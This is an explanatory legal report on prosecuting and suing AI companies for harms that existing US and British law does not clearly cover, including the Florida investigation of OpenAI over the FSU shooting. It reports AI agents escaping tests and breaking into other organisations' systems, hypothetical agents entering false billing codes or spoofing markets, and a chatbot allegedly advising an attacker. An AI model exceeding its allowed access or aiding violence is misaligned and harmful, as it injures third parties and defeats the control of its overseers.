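# Enforcement against AI companies for harms that existing statutes do not clearly cover

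## Who enforces the law against AI companies, and where the statutes run out

Prosecutors, state attorneys general and regulators in the United States are investigating and suing AI companies over harms that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws. Some cases concern what a chatbot told a person who later attacked others. Others concern break-ins to other organisations' computers by AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or using websites to complete a task. A human who did the same things could expect criminal charges, but software cannot commit a crime, and it is often unclear whether the company behind it has committed one.

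In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after prosecutors reviewed the chatbot's conversations with the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier conceded that ChatGPT is not a person but said that his office still had to find out whether OpenAI itself was criminally liable, since there is "nothing new" about corporations being held responsible for crimes.

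### The enforcers

The public bodies that can bring a case against a company have very different powers. District attorneys, the elected prosecutors of counties or districts, bring most criminal cases, and in some states they can also sue businesses in civil court. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, the attorney general, any district attorney and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue over unfair business practices in the name of the people of the state. San Francisco's city attorney, the city's own lawyer, has this power, so OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, could face a civil suit from the city as well as from the state.

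A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. In most states the office draws its authority from common law, meaning custom and past court decisions, according to *Powers and Duties* by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). That authority can include going to court to end a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Only the attorneys general of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute any violation of their state's criminal law, and nearly all the others share criminal jurisdiction with district attorneys, according to Toth (2018), in *Attorneys General and Criminal Law*. Consumer protection is the one field where they all have clear authority. Every state authorises its attorney general to enforce a law against unfair or deceptive practices, according to the online casebook H2O's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*,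 and attorneys general often do so in coalitions. By June 2026 a group of 42 was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, usually after an FBI investigation, and has wide discretion over which cases to take. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress in September 2026 that the bureau would concentrate on people who build AI models to commit crimes. If it does, it will leave companies that were merely careless to the states and civil regulators.

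The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is the main federal civil regulator. It cannot prosecute crimes. In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) describes two routes: it can hold a trial-like proceeding before an administrative law judge inside the agency, or ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Licensing bodies enforce rules through permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for instance, decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads, and it can suspend a permit without proving a crime. Licensing bodies have this power only over AI companies whose products need a permit.

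### Criminal cases, civil cases and demands for evidence

In a criminal case, the government accuses someone of an offence and seeks punishment. The prosecutor must prove every part of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in American law. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can fine it or place it on probation. Slabe (2026) writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a conviction publicly condemns the conduct, whereas damages "only move money between two parties".

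In a civil case, the enforcer asks for money or an injunction and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Evidence too weak for a conviction can therefore be enough to win a civil suit. An enforcer with both civil and criminal powers can use both. In June 2026, while the criminal inquiry was open, the Florida Attorney General also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had put speed to market ahead of users' safety.

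Enforcers can demand evidence before they file a case, a power that most private litigants lack. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A civil investigative demand can require either of these, as well as written answers to questions. When the FTC's consumer protection staff investigate unfair or deceptive practices, they may use only civil investigative demands, not subpoenas. A company that objects can petition the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company faces penalties for contempt only if it defies the court's order.

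Florida's prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm and on cooperation with the police. They also asked for organisation charts for three dates and lists of the staff who worked on ChatGPT. These records could help establish who made decisions at the company and what those people knew, which gives some idea of the case the prosecutors hope to build.

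Investigations also tend to escalate. On 3 August 2026, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an account of how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI was not legally required to answer the letter, but three weeks later one member of the coalition issued a subpoena, which is legally binding (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

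Even a subpoena may produce little information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

### The parts of a crime

Most crimes require both a prohibited act and a mental state. If a crime is defined by a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused that result. The *Model Penal Code* states these elements most clearly. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962 as a template for legislatures. It is not itself law, but many states have copied parts of it.

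Under the Code, an act is a "bodily movement", and a person is guilty only if they acted voluntarily or failed to do something they were physically able to do. Autonomous output, meaning text or actions that an AI system produces without anyone at the company choosing them, is not a person's bodily movement. The prosecutor therefore has to find an earlier human decision, such as releasing a model or testing it behind weak barriers. A failure to act is a harder basis for a charge, because it counts only if the offence expressly covers omissions or some other law imposed a duty to act. An employee who reads a user's violent messages commits no crime by not calling the police, unless a law required the call.

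The Code recognises four mental states, which the U.S. Supreme Court ranked from most to least blameworthy in *Borden v. United States* (2021). The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which an engineer runs a test and an AI agent escapes from it into another company's server.

| Mental state | The Code's test for a harmful result | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants the agent to break in |
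| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no wish for a break-in but is practically certain that one will follow |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | Has seen the agent escape before and runs the test again with the same barrier |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | Never considers that the agent might get out, though a reasonable engineer would have |

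Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires that the person noticed the risk, which is why internal warnings and earlier incidents matter so much as evidence. Criminal negligence requires a "gross deviation" from the standard of care, so carelessness that would lose a company a civil suit may fall well short of it.

The mental state often decides how serious the crime is. Under the Code's homicide provisions, causing a death purposely or knowingly is murder, causing it recklessly is ordinarily manslaughter, and causing it negligently is negligent homicide. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the Code by default requires at least recklessness. Some regulatory offences require no mental state, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Mens Rea*, but Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has largely confined these to offences with modest penalties.

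To prove causation, a prosecutor must show that the harm would not have happened without the accused's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough to justify blame. When a chatbot's user commits violence, the user's own decision makes that link harder to prove. Accomplice liability can avoid this problem because it makes a person guilty of a crime they helped or encouraged someone else to commit. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who carries it out. But an accomplice must also have a guilty mental state, so the prosecutor still has to prove that someone at the company had one.

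### No punishment without a law

A company committed no crime, however reckless it was, if no criminal law covered its conduct at the time. The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing *ex post facto* laws, which criminalise conduct or increase the punishment for it after it has happened. If Congress made it a crime in 2027 to let an AI agent escape from a test, prosecutors could not use that law against any company for the escapes of 2026. Ignorance of an existing law, by contrast, is rarely a defence, so a company that never read the hacking statute is still bound by it.

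Two further principles limit how far prosecutors can stretch existing laws. One is fair notice. A criminal law must tell people what it prohibits "in language that the common world will understand", a phrase that *Vagueness Avoidance*, a law review article, quotes from a 2023 Supreme Court decision. An unclear law also invites arbitrary enforcement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, and courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. The Supreme Court struck down three related federal provisions for vagueness in a recent series of cases.

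Under the rule of lenity, a court that finds a criminal statute ambiguous reads it in the defendant's favour. *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes* (Johnson, 2024) examined the 43 cases in which the Supreme Court interpreted criminal statutes between its 2013 and 2022 terms. The Court tended to choose the narrow reading, but it never firmly relied on lenity to do so. An AI company's defence lawyers can therefore expect a sympathetic hearing for a narrow reading, but they cannot count on the rule alone to win it.

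None of this protects a company merely because its technology is new. Prosecutors may apply an existing statute to AI if its wording covers the conduct.

### Why civil law stretches further

Civil law gives enforcers more room than criminal law, partly because the standard of proof is lower. The constitutional ban on retroactive laws is aimed at punishment, so legislatures are freer to attach civil liability to past events, although courts will not assume that they meant to. Civil statutes can also rest on very broad standards. Heather (2021), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, observed that Congress deliberately did not define what violates the FTC Act. Under the current test, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it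 is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Neither test mentions technology or requires criminal intent. California's law is similarly broad and covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice".

Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on that law and on public nuisance. He alleges that the company was "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". Those allegations would not establish a crime that requires knowledge of the break-in itself. A company can know its safeguards are inadequate without being practically certain that an agent will enter a particular company's servers, and foreseeability is closer to negligence. Bonta may not need to prove more than he alleges in a civil case over unfair practices or a nuisance.

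The FTC Act's general ban is broad, but the FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of it. The company must have broken an existing order or a specific rule, or have known that the agency had already condemned the practice in a litigated case.

### Three kinds of statutory gap

A statutory gap exists when harm has occurred but no law clearly makes the company's part in it an offence or a violation. In the simplest case, no law addresses the conduct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several states already had statutes on advanced AI, but arguably none of them required OpenAI to report the incident, according to a legal analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that Slabe cites.

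Another gap arises when a law covers the act but requires a mental state that no human had. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the intrusion would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached (CyberScoop, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to break in.

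In the remaining kind of case, a law covers the company's conduct but an immunity blocks the claim. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. If a swindler posts a fraudulent advertisement on a website, a state's consumer protection law might well cover the site's part in the fraud, but Section 230 would usually defeat the claim. Whether a chatbot's answers count as content from someone else is contested. AI companies may also gain their own immunity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed, Tucker reported.

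An enforcer's options depend on the kind of gap in the law. If the only missing element of a crime is the required mental state, a civil claim may still succeed. If no law covers the conduct, a state legislature can pass one, but it cannot make past conduct a crime. A federal immunity is harder to overcome because it can block state civil claims as well as state prosecutions, and a state legislature cannot repeal it.

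## Proving a company's intent when its product acted by itself

American courts regularly convict companies of crimes that require knowledge or intent. Because a company has no mind of its own, courts attribute to it the acts and mental states of people in the company. These attribution rules assume that some person committed the offence, but there may be no such person when an AI system does the damage.

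### How a company becomes guilty

The federal rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Railroads had to publish their freight rates and charge every customer the same. The New York Central usually charged 23 cents per 100 pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit, but its traffic managers privately agreed to refund 5 cents to keep the sugar from going by water. A jury convicted the assistant traffic manager and the company, and the company's fines totaled $108,000.

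The railroad objected that this punished innocent shareholders for a crime that neither they nor the board had authorised. The Court replied that a company can act only through its people and that this one had profited from what they did. Employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed on the job, and the Court said that it was going "only a step farther" by imposing a criminal penalty. The statute in the case expressly made railroads answerable for their employees, but later federal courts applied the same reasoning to crimes in general. A prosecutor now has to prove three things:

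1. An employee, or someone else acting for the company, committed the offence with the mental state it requires.
2. That person was doing the kind of work the company had given them.
3. That person meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The second and third requirements are easy to meet. In a 1972 case, a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier as part of an illegal boycott. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though his managers had told him not to take part. Good rules and training are therefore no defence under federal law, although prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge a company.

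### What is missing when software acts

An article on the legal site Mondaq applies the rule to two hypothetical cases. In one, a struggling hospital has an AI agent bill the government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts entering false billing codes that inflate the payments. In the other, a small trading firm's AI agent treats "spoofing" (placing orders to move the market while planning to cancel them) as legal because it learned from an outdated copy of the federal statutes.

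Both agents did the work they were given and did it for the company's benefit. But the prosecutor cannot meet the first requirement, because health care fraud is a crime only if someone acts "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knew about the false codes. The staff were at worst negligent, which is not enough for either offence.

The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law of agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot themselves be agents in the legal sense. A court could in theory still treat the AI agent itself as the employee. According to the Mondaq article, even if a court accepted that software can have intent, investigators often could not reconstruct how it reached a decision. Detailed logs may help, but a log of the software's plans does not prove that any human knew of them.

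The hospital may still be liable, however, if its finance director saw income jump with no rise in patients, suspected the billing agent and told staff not to look into it. Courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that the person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Evidence of what employees knew or suspected can also matter after an AI agent's first break-in, because those who have read the incident report can no longer say they did not know what the agent might do.

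### Recklessness in the decision to release or test

When no employee carried out the act, most attempts to prove a company's intent look for an earlier human decision. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, applies this idea to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment with one link to the outside through another company's software. The lawyers think a prosecutor could plausibly call that setup reckless, because people chose to combine a capable model, a hacking task, weakened safeguards and a route out.

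The incidents Anthropic reported, in which its models entered the systems of three organisations, would make a weaker case. The company attributed them to a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. If no employee knew about the connection or had noticed a warning sign, nobody consciously disregarded the risk it created, and the company was at most negligent.

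Even a clearly reckless decision helps the prosecutor only if recklessness is enough for the offence, as it ordinarily is for manslaughter. The hacking provision that Cohen and colleagues rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage", so the prosecutor must still prove that the intrusion was intentional. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to assess intent under that law when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

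The person must also have been aware of the specific risk at issue. An engineer may know that a chatbot makes factual mistakes without realizing that it might help someone plan a shooting. And the risk must be unjustifiable, so the defendant can argue that the work had value. A company that tests whether a model can hack is partly trying to prevent later harm, and a jury might accept some danger for that purpose if the company had contained the test sensibly.

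Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks of each test, the containment measures and who approved them, since such a record can help defeat a charge of recklessness. But the record can also help prove the charge if, for example, a memo identifies a likely escape route and its readers leave the route open to save a week. The memo shows that they knew of the danger, and it gives the prosecutor most of the evidence needed. A company that keeps no records avoids creating this evidence, but it has less to show that it took care.

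### Software as an innocent instrument

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. If a smuggler hides drugs in an unsuspecting traveller's bag, only the smuggler is guilty. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and the Model Penal Code has a similar rule for using an "innocent or irresponsible person". *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, applies the idea to AI, with the software in the traveller's place and the programmer or user as the offender.

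Treating an AI agent as a tool works well when the person using it intends the crime. An employee who tells an agent to steal a rival's files is as guilty as one who steals them by hand, even if the agent chose the method, and the company is liable in the same way. Cohen and colleagues point to Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 and did damage without further direction from him. A court upheld his conviction, but Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers.

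The theory adds little when nobody told the AI system to break the law. The smuggler is guilty because of a criminal purpose that the traveller lacks. If the people behind the software also lack that purpose, the prosecutor has an innocent instrument but no one who used it to commit a crime. For such cases, Hallevy also suggested holding programmers or users responsible for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. That amounts to convicting them of negligence, for failing to foresee what they should have foreseen, and negligence is not enough for most serious crimes.

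### Adding up what different employees knew

In a large company, one employee may know that a safeguard is off while another knows that the test system is connected to the internet, without either realising that an escape is likely. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can attribute their combined knowledge to the company.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each below that amount, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until after a grand jury subpoenaed it. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another a third, "the bank knows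 them all". The bank argued that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result. It upheld all 31 convictions, although the jury had acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers.

The decision helps prosecutors less than the instruction suggests. The offence required the bank to break the rule wilfully. To find wilfulness, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, so adding up facts was not enough on its own. Prosecutors might well have won without adding up facts, because there was also strong evidence of individual knowledge. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose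 not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo had also explained the rule to branch managers and head tellers.

Other courts have since resisted the doctrine. In 2009, in the government's civil racketeering case against tobacco companies, the federal appeals court in Washington doubted that a court could combine several employees' states of mind to establish a company's intent. The Mondaq article quotes the appeals court as saying that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". A year later the same court rejected collective knowledge as proof of the mental state required by the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government.

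A 2010 Massachusetts decision is even closer to the problem of AI. A nursing home resident died when her wheelchair fell down the front steps, after staff errors had left her without the alarm bracelet she was supposed to wear. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter and tried to prove recklessness by combining the conduct of several employees. The state's highest court held that the company could be guilty only if at least one employee had individually been reckless, even if several had been careless.

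Against an AI company, collective knowledge is most useful where an offence requires knowledge of a fact or a legal duty, such as an obligation to report an incident. "Flagrant organizational indifference" may be more useful to prosecutors than adding up what individual employees knew, because it focuses on how the company trained its staff and responded to warnings. But the First Circuit approved the indifference theory in a case against a bank that had broken a clear regulatory duty, and many AI companies have no comparable duty.

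### Offences that need no guilty mind

Some regulatory offences require no mental state, so prosecutors don't have to prove the company's intent. The best-known examples are in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which makes it a misdemeanour to ship contaminated or mislabelled food or drugs, even by honest mistake. Prosecutors can also charge executives under the act through the responsible officer rule, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases.

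In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug wholesaler had shipped mislabelled and substandard products. The jury convicted its general manager but not the company, and the Court upheld the conviction although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), rats had infested a warehouse of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, had left the matter to subordinates. The Court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined only $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

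The rule would be easy to apply to AI companies in one respect. It depends on an executive's power to fix a problem, which prosecutors can show with organisation charts and approval records. But it applies only where a statute already makes the conduct a crime. Park was guilty because a statute made it a crime to hold food in a dirty warehouse, and no general federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe chatbot or to let an AI agent escape. A prosecutor might be able to use the rule in the narrow case where a company markets its software for diagnosing or treating illness, because such software can count as a medical device under the same food and drug law.

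Legislatures could extend the rule to AI, as the Mondaq article suggests, but courts are uneasy about prison for people who did nothing blameworthy. The article cites a federal appeals decision holding that a "responsible relation" to an offence is not enough when imprisonment is possible. *Park* withstands this objection partly because it requires that the defendant had authority and failed to use it.

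### Senior managers in the Model Penal Code and in Britain

The Model Penal Code attributes fewer employees' crimes to the company than the federal courts do. For most traditional crimes, including homicide, a company is guilty only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. The term covers officers and others whose responsibilities are so great that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. A junior engineer who recklessly runs a dangerous test would make a company liable under the federal rule but not under this one, unless someone senior authorised or recklessly tolerated it.

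The words "recklessly tolerated" apply only if executives tolerated an offence. They may well have tolerated a product they knew to be dangerous, but if only software acted and no human committed an offence, they had no offence to tolerate. Prosecutors in states that follow the Code would do better to argue that the senior manager's own decision to release the product was the reckless act.

Britain started with a narrower rule. In a 1971 case about a supermarket price, the House of Lords held that a Tesco shop manager was not the company's "directing mind", so his fault did not count as Tesco's. In large companies, hardly anyone below the board qualified. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is also guilty of fraud, bribery, money laundering or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Prosecutors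 need not show that the company benefited. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the company or a substantial part of it, whatever their title. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to all crimes.

This makes it easier to connect a guilty manager to the company, but there must still be one. By contrast, under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's part in the failure must be substantial, but the prosecutor does not have to prove what any individual knew or intended. Jurors may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and a court can also order the company to correct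 the problem and publicise its conviction.

A British prosecutor could therefore examine a chatbot company's whole release process, including who reviewed the safety tests, what happened to bad results, and whether staff had time to act on them. The duty of care would be the main obstacle. A company plausibly owes one to its own users, but English courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's deliberate violence. The act also covers only deaths, so it would not apply if an AI agent broke into a company's servers. And prosecutors have used it mostly against small and medium-sized firms, where directors are close to the work. The first company convicted, in 2011, was a geological survey firm with a handful of employees, one of whom had died when a trench collapsed.

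### When a rare failure becomes a near certainty

AI companies measure how often their models fail, so they can estimate how many failures to expect. In a hypothetical example, a firm's tests show that its chatbot gives harmful help in 1 of every 100,000 conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence. The firm expects a million such conversations next year. If the failure rate stays the same, it should expect about ten harmful answers.

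| Dangerous conversations (invented) | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

Under the Model Penal Code, knowledge means practical certainty. A firm is practically certain that its product will give harmful help at some point during the year, but nowhere near certain that it will do so in any particular conversation. Whether the firm has knowledge therefore seems to depend on whether the relevant conduct is a single answer or the decision to release the product.

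The law professor Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing an activity will statistically harm someone is usually much less blameworthy than knowing an act will harm a particular person. A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some workers will die, but we do not regard a builder who takes proper precautions as a knowing killer. The table shows why scale is a poor test of guilt. A firm with 10,000 dangerous conversations and a firm with a million may have the same product and take the same care, yet only the larger one would count as knowing that its product will harm someone. The American Law Institute's summary of tort law similarly limits this kind of knowledge to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small, localised group.

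A large firm chooses its scale, profits from it and is the only party that can see the total. Those facts matter, but they fit better under recklessness, which depends on whether a risk was justified. Suppose a new filter would cut the failure rate by nine-tenths. It would prevent about one harmful answer in eleven years at the small firm and nine a year at the large one. If the filter was affordable, the large firm's decision to go without it would be hard to defend. If no workable safeguard existed and the product did a great deal of good, the large firm might be neither knowing nor reckless.

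A harmful answer also may not lead to a crime. If one in 50 of them led to an attack (again an invented figure), the firm should expect 0.2 attacks a year, or roughly an 18% chance of at least one. That is well short of practical certainty, so a murder charge based on knowledge would fail even if a court added up all the conversations. An 18% chance of a deadly attack could still be a substantial enough risk to support a finding of recklessness.

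The numbers may also be known to different employees. If a safety researcher knows the failure rate and a sales forecaster knows the expected number of conversations, only someone who multiplies the two learns that harm is nearly certain. A court that followed *Bank of New England* might combine what the two employees know and treat the company as knowing the result. The Massachusetts court would look for a person who had actually seen the risk, so a prosecutor would be wise to look for an email or slide that showed an executive both numbers.

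### Punishing the AI, extending the corporate mind or dropping intent

Legal scholars disagree about whether to broaden the idea of a guilty mind or abandon it. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered convicting the AI system itself for "hard AI crimes", harms that would be criminal if a person caused them but that cannot be traced to any sufficiently blameworthy human. They answered the objection that software has no mind by pointing out that the law already attributes mental states to companies. A court could say that an AI system had a purpose if the system kept adjusting its behaviour to make some outcome more likely.

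Abbott and Sarch nevertheless advised against punishing AI. Doing so would mean treating it as a legal person, which could lead to demands that it have rights, and they thought more modest reforms would achieve most of the benefits. They preferred new offences for people who develop or use AI carelessly, wider civil liability, and a designated "responsible person" for an AI system. Convicting software also poses a practical difficulty, because it has no money and its owner would have to pay any fine, and the law could fine the owner directly. Under their alternative, however, a company might name a junior employee as the responsible person, and that employee could take the blame without having had the power to stop a release. A legislature could avoid this by requiring real authority, as the Court did in *Park*.

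Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI's workings as part of the company rather than put the AI itself on trial. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he drew on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful man who relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis argued that a company that relies on an algorithm in this way can have knowledge through it. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he proposed that an algorithm's harmful conduct should count as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it.

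The proposal would resolve the hospital case, because the hospital controlled its billing agent and kept the money. It is less clear how it would apply to a chatbot that one company trains, another builds into an app and a user steers towards violence, because all three have some control and may benefit. A court applying the proposal could also convict a hospital of fraud even if its staff had supervised the agent carefully and stopped it at the first sign of trouble. A fraud conviction is supposed to condemn dishonesty, and nobody in that case would have been dishonest. Judges who read criminal statutes narrowly are unlikely to allow such a conviction unless a legislature authorizes it.

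Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, so rules that depend on intention could let companies escape liability by using software in place of people. They would instead hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. Where a law requires intent, a court could treat the system as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

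Civil courts routinely apply objective standards, so much of this would require little change in a suit for damages. It would be harder in criminal cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their acts. Such an instruction relieves the prosecutor of the duty to prove intent. A legislature could avoid the presumption by writing an offence that requires only negligence, an option the Mondaq article also raises. It would then have to decide how careless a company must be to be criminally liable. The usual standard, a gross departure from reasonable care, is difficult to apply in an industry with few settled standards of care.

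## Chatbots that advised attackers, and what prosecutors have done

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire at the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed two men who worked on campus and wounded six others by most counts, or five by some. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university and the stepson of a sheriff's deputy. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

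Prosecutors have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that in the hours before the attack, Ikner's account sent ChatGPT questions about suicide, when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting there, and how many victims usually attract media attention. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says ChatGPT gave advice about the gun, the ammunition and the time of day.

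No jury has yet heard this evidence. When one does, it will have to consider Ikner's questions separately from ChatGPT's answers, because the questions may show what he was planning, but only the answers could count as help.

### The Florida investigation

Uthmeier opened a civil inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026. At a press conference on 21 April, he announced that his department's Office of Statewide Prosecution had begun a criminal inquiry. He said it would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

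The office's subpoena covered OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. It covered the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting. Prosecutors asked for every version of each policy and the dates of any changes, which would show what rules applied on the day of the shooting and whether OpenAI tightened them afterwards. They also asked for all of OpenAI's public statements about the shooting, and for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff as of 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025.

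The Florida Attorney General's published list does not mention internal emails, safety tests or any review of Ikner's account. Prosecutors would need such records to prove what a particular person at OpenAI knew, so the subpoena was probably only a first step.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company says that after the shooting it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police. Nothing made public so far suggests that any employee had read his conversations before the attack.

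Later in April, Uthmeier extended the investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. On 8 September he said his office was still examining how much executives knew and how involved they were (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). At the same event he called for a new criminal law to cover such cases, which suggests that he doubts existing law is enough. Later that month his office made a new filing in its separate civil suit against OpenAI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). By early December 2026, it had announced no criminal charges against the company or its staff.

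The murder case against Ikner may be one reason to wait before charging OpenAI. If the state argued that ChatGPT was partly to blame for the murders, Ikner's lawyers could repeat that argument when they ask a jury not to sentence him to death. Jack Campbell, the state attorney (Florida's name for a district attorney) prosecuting Ikner, has refused to discuss the ChatGPT evidence before the trial. WTXL reported that the court has moved the trial from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, partly because the defence is still working on questions about Ikner's mental state.

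Uthmeier's office might also face a dispute over its authority. The Office of Statewide Prosecution can generally prosecute only certain crimes that affect more than one of Florida's judicial circuits, the state's trial court districts. OpenAI could argue that a shooting on one campus does not qualify.

### Could OpenAI be an accomplice to murder?

An accomplice is a "principal" to the crime under Florida law, so the charge against OpenAI would be murder. Under the state's standard jury instructions, prosecutors would have to prove that someone else committed or attempted the crime, that the accused did or said something that helped or encouraged that person, and that the accused consciously intended the crime to happen.

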